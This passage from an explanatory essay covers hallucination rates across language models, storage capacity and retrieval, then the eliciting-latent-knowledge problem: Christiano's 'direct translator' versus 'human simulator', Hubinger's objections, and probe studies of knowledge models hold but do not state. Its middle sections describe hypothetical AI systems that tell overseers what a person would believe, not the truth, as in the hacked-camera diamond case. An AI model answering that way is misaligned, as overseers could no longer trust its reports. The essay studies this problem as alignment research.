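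Hallucination rates differ widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, yet had a hallucination rate of 59%. In the standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. This implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, so a model does not have to be large or store many facts to avoid guessing.

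Guessing rates also haven't simply fallen with time. In an earlier snapshot of the test's first version, Artificial Analysis recorded a guessing rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.1. Li found rates of 98% to 99% on the rarer questions for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, and 3% to 4% for the smallest GPT-5 models. Differences this large between neighbouring models are more likely to come from the later training that shapes how models answer than from how many facts they have stored.

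Error rates also depend on the type of question. Models in Li's study got 37% to 47% of questions about founding years wrong, but fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Almost any four-digit number looks plausible as a year, and a model can guess a suitable century from general knowledge.

A higher net score can therefore mean more knowledge or only more caution. When Gemini 4 Argon appeared in September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's gains on a broader index partly to fewer hallucinations. Accuracy is a better guide to stored facts, although a model that often declines to answer may leave out some facts it has stored. The highest accuracy has risen from 56% in the earlier snapshot to 79% now, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Developers of the leading models do not publish model sizes, so we cannot tell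 how much of the improvement came from additional parameters.

### Adding capacity more cheaply

A dense network uses every parameter to process every token, so adding room for facts also adds computation. A mixture-of-experts layer avoids this by dividing its parameters into many separate blocks, called experts, and using a small router to select a few of them for each token. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for each token.

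How much a mixture-of-experts model knows seems to depend more on its total parameters than on the parameters active for each token. Among the 41 such models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and active parameters explained 41%. At the slope Li measured for these models, going from 32 billion parameters to a trillion adds about 22 percentage points of accuracy. Total and active parameters tend to rise together, so this comparison is not decisive, but a controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with 32 experts per layer on their invented biographies and found that capacity was only 1.3 times lower than in dense networks with the same total parameters, although each token used under 9% of them.

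Experts relax the limit on capacity and so should lower the threshold frequency. They do not supply the exposures that a rare fact needs.

A lookup memory adds a large table to the network, and each token retrieves a few entries from it. *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges et al., 2024) added up to 128 billion parameters in such tables. The resulting models outperformed dense ones that used more than twice as much computation, with the largest gains on factual questions. DeepSeek's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) replaced some of the experts in a 27-billion-parameter model with a table indexed by short sequences of tokens. At the same total size and computation, the model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. The table may have taken over storing fixed phrases and names, leaving the rest of the network more room for general procedures.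 How well training stores a fact in the table still depends on how often the text repeats that fact.

Longer reasoning does not increase how much a model can store. Across 30 pairs of models with and without it, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points, mostly on questions of medium difficulty, with no gain on the most obscure ones. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact it has stored, such as a founding year, but cannot supply one that is missing.

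Retrieval removes more of the limits. When someone asks a question, a search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, so a fact needs no space in the network and can come from a single document the model never saw in training. In the Active Reading experiments of Lin and colleagues, putting the financial reports in the prompt helped the model far more than any extra training on them. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work in which smaller models with retrieval outperformed much larger ones without it on less popular facts.

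The model still got more than half of the financial questions wrong, so having the right document is not always enough. A model also has to find the relevant passage and interpret it, which depends on general rules it learned in training. For the village, a good search would find the day for clearing the ditches, but it would also return the same three documents that disagree about the fine.

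## Does a true world model lead to true answers?

A model that represents the facts correctly can answer a question by reporting them honestly or by predicting what a person would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) illustrate the difference with a diamond watched by a camera. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report the facts it represents internally.) Suppose a thief steals the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture still shows it in place. A system that is good at predicting events in the room may well represent the theft. If someone asks whether the diamond is still there, a direct translator puts what the world model represents into words and answers "no". A human simulator uses the same world model to predict what a person looking at the picture would believe, so it answers "yes".

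Training on human text rewards the human simulator directly, because the text records what people said. A model could therefore repeat the popular errors that TruthfulQA tests for even if it had stored the truth. Developers who want honest answers have to train for them separately, and that training could produce either a direct translator or a better human simulator.

### A trillion bits that cancel out

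In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, describes a simple way to train for honesty. Developers train one system both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. They train it only on questions that people can answer reliably, and hope it will be just as honest about everything else. But a human simulator and a direct translator give the same answers to those questions, so developers cannot use the training data to distinguish the two.

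Christiano argued in 2021 that training may then favour the human simulator because it is simpler. He imagined a system that watches several days of video and answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Both ways of answering need a model of Alice, the trains and much else, which he supposed takes a trillion bits. In his example, the direct translator needs another 10,000 bits for the rules that connect the world model's internal representations to words. The human simulator needs only 1,000 more, because the world model already contains people and the way they talk, and the simulator just has to pick out the answer a person would give in the predicted world.

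The totals are:

direct translator: 1,000,000,000,000 + 10,000 bits

human simulator: 1,000,000,000,000 + 1,000 bits

For a learner that prefers the shortest description, only the 9,000-bit difference matters, even though it is less than a hundred-millionth of either total. The trillion bits appear in both totals, so they cancel. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the human simulator starts out 2^9,000 times as probable as the direct translator. Making the world model larger or more useful doesn't change this ratio as long as the lengths of the two answering parts stay the same.

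The world model can be worth the capacity it uses because it helps to predict many different things. The direct translator can't, because the human simulator already predicts every answer in the training data. Adding more contexts doesn't help, since the direct translator wouldn't improve the predictions in any of them.

Human mistakes add to the direct translator's disadvantage. It has to treat each one as an exception, which takes extra bits, as an exception to any rule does, while the human simulator can predict at least some of them. If the translator needs 10 more bits than the simulator for each mistake, 900 mistakes double its disadvantage.

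These figures are illustrations, and Christiano did not measure them. The direct translator would also take up a trivial share of a real network's capacity. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, its 10,000 bits fit into 5,000 parameters. Training answers that would make the translator worth learning are scarce. About 900 true answers would make up for the extra bits the translator needs, if the human simulator predicted each one 10 bits worse than the translator does. But a person or procedure has to produce those answers, and the system could learn to predict that source instead.

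Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised this last difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They proved that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. A system that simulates the evaluator gets the same feedback as an honest one wherever the evaluator is right. The theorem doesn't establish which system training is likely to produce. Christiano's argument is about that likelihood, and it depends on how strongly real training favours short descriptions.

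### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano also proposed a way to remove the human simulator's advantage. A direct translator and a human simulator would both answer questions using the same world model, and training would require them to agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly. In an ordinary system, the world model describes people in full, and the simulator gets the meaning of words from that description. Christiano wanted to specify the meaning of words first and use it to shorten the description of people.

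The description has two stages. The first contains both answering parts and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. If the whole world model is N bits long, this stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the rest of the world model, including the people, which would normally take another N/2 bits. But the two answering parts must agree, which rules out most ways of filling in the rest, so specifying the right one takes fewer bits.

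For example, if there are 1,024 equally likely ways to complete the world model, specifying one takes 10 bits. If the two answering parts agree in only 128 of them, requiring them to agree saves 3 bits, because specifying one of those 128 takes 7.

In Christiano's example, using language correctly takes 10,000 bits to specify. He assumed that people drawn at random would use it correctly about as rarely as rules drawn at random would, which is one time in 2^10,000. Requiring agreement then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

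(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This takes the same resources as a system with only a human simulator. The saving offsets the resources the direct translator needs, but it doesn't give honesty any advantage.

To provide one, Christiano suggested a second, more careful way of producing training answers, using more cameras, more witnesses and help from AI systems. These answers would correct some of the mistakes in the ordinary ones. He supposed that simulating the careful procedure takes 2,000 bits, because it is more complicated than one person's judgement. A direct translator paired with a simulator of ordinary answers still takes N + 1,000 bits. A system that simulates the careful procedure in both parts takes N + 2,000 bits, so the honest system's description is now 1,000 bits shorter.

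The calculation holds only if several conditions are met. The questions must be varied enough to determine how people use language in general, and the answers must contain no mistakes that the system could detect. In Christiano's example, if the labellers miss a chair hidden from view and the system has not detected it either, their wrong answer does little harm. Random worlds must be no better than random rules at producing correct language. Finally, agreement between the careful and ordinary procedures must not be too surprising, or a system that simulates both would also get a large saving.

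Christiano called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and thought it fairly unlikely that the details would hold up. He was especially uneasy about one step in the training algorithm. A network can make its two answering parts agree by representing a simpler world in which every question has an easy answer. He would prevent this by holding the translator fixed when training for agreement, but that made the method much harder to analyse. He also didn't know whether the whole problem was one of the core difficulties of alignment or a fairly unimportant special case.

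### Hubinger's objections

Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, worked through the proposal with Christiano and first asked whether it was needed. A world model that contains people already contains much about language, and a direct translator might reuse this instead of specifying it again. Hubinger thought it very plausible that reusing it would remove the translator's disadvantage. This would not work if the world model described people neuron by neuron, because the meanings of words would then be hard to extract. It would also not work if actual human reasoning was the easiest thing to extract, because a translator built from that would repeat people's mistakes.

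Hubinger assumed that the problem is real and looked for other systems that could shorten their descriptions in the same way. The most damaging objection to the original proposal uses the training data. A system could replace the agreement requirement with another, such as requiring the world model to correctly predict the second half of every training video from the first. Very few world models meet this requirement, so once it is stated, most of the world model needs little further description, probably including how people use language. Requiring the answering parts to agree then shortens the description very little, so including the direct translator once again makes the total description longer.

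The savings can also overlap in other ways. For example, requiring the world model to be logically consistent might already determine part of how the people in it talk. The proposal also relies on the world model dividing neatly into a part without people and a part with them, and specifying that division may take extra bits.

Hubinger tried to repair the proposal by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, not just the training data, whenever a person should be able to understand the question. This makes the attack with the training videos much harder but allows another. The world model can describe people who understand nothing, which is very simple to do, and then the requirement never applies. Hubinger named this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to the repaired version. In a subtler attack, the world model describes people who always avoid some complicated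 situation, such as living for a million years, so the system never has to work out what they would say in it.

These are strong objections to Christiano's method. They don't show that the direct translator must require more resources, and Hubinger's opening point gives good reason to doubt that it always does. Hubinger also remained optimistic that researchers could find better training methods, because they had explored so few.

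### Does translation get more expensive with scale?

Christiano's example keeps the complexity of the direct translator fixed, but that complexity may depend on the size of the world model. The Alignment Research Center's original report on eliciting latent knowledge examines this possibility. In the report, the predictor may represent the world in terms very different from ours. The human simulator can be more complex than the translator at first, because it needs its own description of how a person understands the world, while the translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor.

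This may reverse as the predictor grows. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator has to recognise which of them are people. If it represents only molecules, the translator also has to recognise objects among the molecules. Atoms or fields would add further steps. The difficulty of simulating a person stays the same, because it depends only on that person's understanding.

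Suppose the human simulator takes 50,000 bits, and translation takes 20,000 bits at first and 10,000 more for every extra step. The two are equal after three extra steps, and beyond that the human simulator takes fewer bits. The report does not consider the physics example realistic, and notes that the physical world has only finite complexity. It expresses more concern about large networks whose internal concepts don't correspond neatly to human ones at any level.

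One reader objected that simulating a person should also become more complex, because the simulated person has learned as much as possible with the help of AI systems, and better AI systems can teach that person more. One author agreed that this had some force but doubted that the growth would continue indefinitely, because there may be a limit to the complexity of what a person can understand. The AI helpers might also share most of their parameters with the predictor, in which case simulating them would add little to the description.

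The same author was more hopeful about computation time. For every question, a human simulator has to reason from the evidence as a person would, whereas a direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor already did. This advantage could keep growing with computing power, but it helps only if training penalises slow answers and includes questions hard enough for the difference to matter.

In another exchange about the report, a reply argued that the translator shouldn't become arbitrarily complex relative to the predictor, so learning both together might not be much harder than learning the predictor alone. This is reassuring about whether an honest system is practical to train, but less reassuring about whether training would find one. The translator and the human simulator again rely on the same predictor, so training could favor the simulator even if it were only slightly simpler than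 the translator.

A system could also combine the two ways of answering. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano considers an AI system that first has to translate its world model into human concepts. The simplest method may be to generate an observation, such as a video, and then work out what state of the world could have produced it, described in human terms. In the case of the stolen diamond, the system would generate the hacked camera's picture and again answer "yes".

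### Predicting people, or reasoning by predicting them

All of this assumes that a model works out the facts before it produces an answer. Christiano questioned that assumption in a comment on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. A model might do its most useful reasoning in order to predict what a person would say, or that reasoning might itself consist of such predictions.

Christiano suggested comparing a model's direct forecast of how a news story will end with the forecast it reaches by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about the ending. If the predicted reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people take. Christiano expected each method to be better in some respects, since models also learn a lot about news stories that people don't know.

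The difference affects where false answers come from. If a model works out the facts before it predicts the human answer, it contains the truth, and a direct translator could report it. If the model reaches its conclusion by copying human reasoning, it may also copy the mistakes, and it may contain no better answer for a translator to report. Jan Kulveit argued in the same discussion that the simplest way to predict a person's systematic error is often to emulate the process that led to it.

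Christiano thought a sufficiently capable model would gain almost nothing from copying human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that point, so how much they will rely on copying until then is an empirical question.

### Do models store answers that they don't give?

Researchers have tried to measure how much factual information models encode but don't output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about who wrote a book, who made a product, who a person's spouse is and which label a musician records for. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and measured how often a given scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

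Gekhman and colleagues scored answers in two ways that used only the model's output: the probability of writing the answer, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. For comparison, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus with a name similar to a BMW engine's. The probability of writing each answer ranked three of the eight answer pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

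The probe did better than every output score for all three models and all four types of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the others even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, because the correct answer was often not among them.

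These results show that a model's answers can differ from the facts it stores, but they do not show that the models were simulating people. The questions were about obscure facts, and there is no reason to think that most people would name BMW as the maker of the bus. The gap may partly reflect how networks learn. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models consistently learn to verify a fact before they can produce it.

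The probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, so a direct translator may be quite short for simple facts. But Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions whose answers they already knew, and its success on those questions can't show that it would give true answers to questions nobody can check.

Some knowledge that seems hidden inside a model is already present in its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of pairs, compared with 89% for the difference between the model's own "yes" and "no" scores. The model was so biased towards "yes" that this difference never changed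 its answer. Correcting the bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores was less than one percentage point, compared with about 8 in the smaller model.

A general bias towards "yes" can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared answers to the same question, and raising every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. More worryingly, Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote free answers, a classifier using ten visible features of the text did at least as well as probes, so a probe may partly detect what correct answers tend to look like.

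A probe for truth may instead detect consistency with the majority of the training examples, which is how Ravfogel and colleagues describe the kind of truth that researchers have found in hidden states. On a topic where most writers are wrong, such a probe would label the popular error as true.

The most relevant tests are therefore on questions that people often get wrong. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a pattern in hidden states that separates correct from incorrect answers. Choosing answers by this pattern, instead of by their probability, raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 38 to 52 percentage points in five models. On tests of ordinary factual knowledge, the gain was at most 32 points. The paper's current title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, is more cautious, so gains of this size may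 not be typical.

We would expect a large gain on TruthfulQA if models stored the truth about common misconceptions but predicted the popular answer. However, a pattern found on ordinary factual questions did not work on TruthfulQA, so Armstrong and colleagues had to find one using labelled questions from that test. That pattern may therefore reflect the wording of TruthfulQA's correct answers. Even if it reflects the truth, the result would show only that these models contain information a direct translator could report, while Christiano's argument is about whether training would produce the translator.
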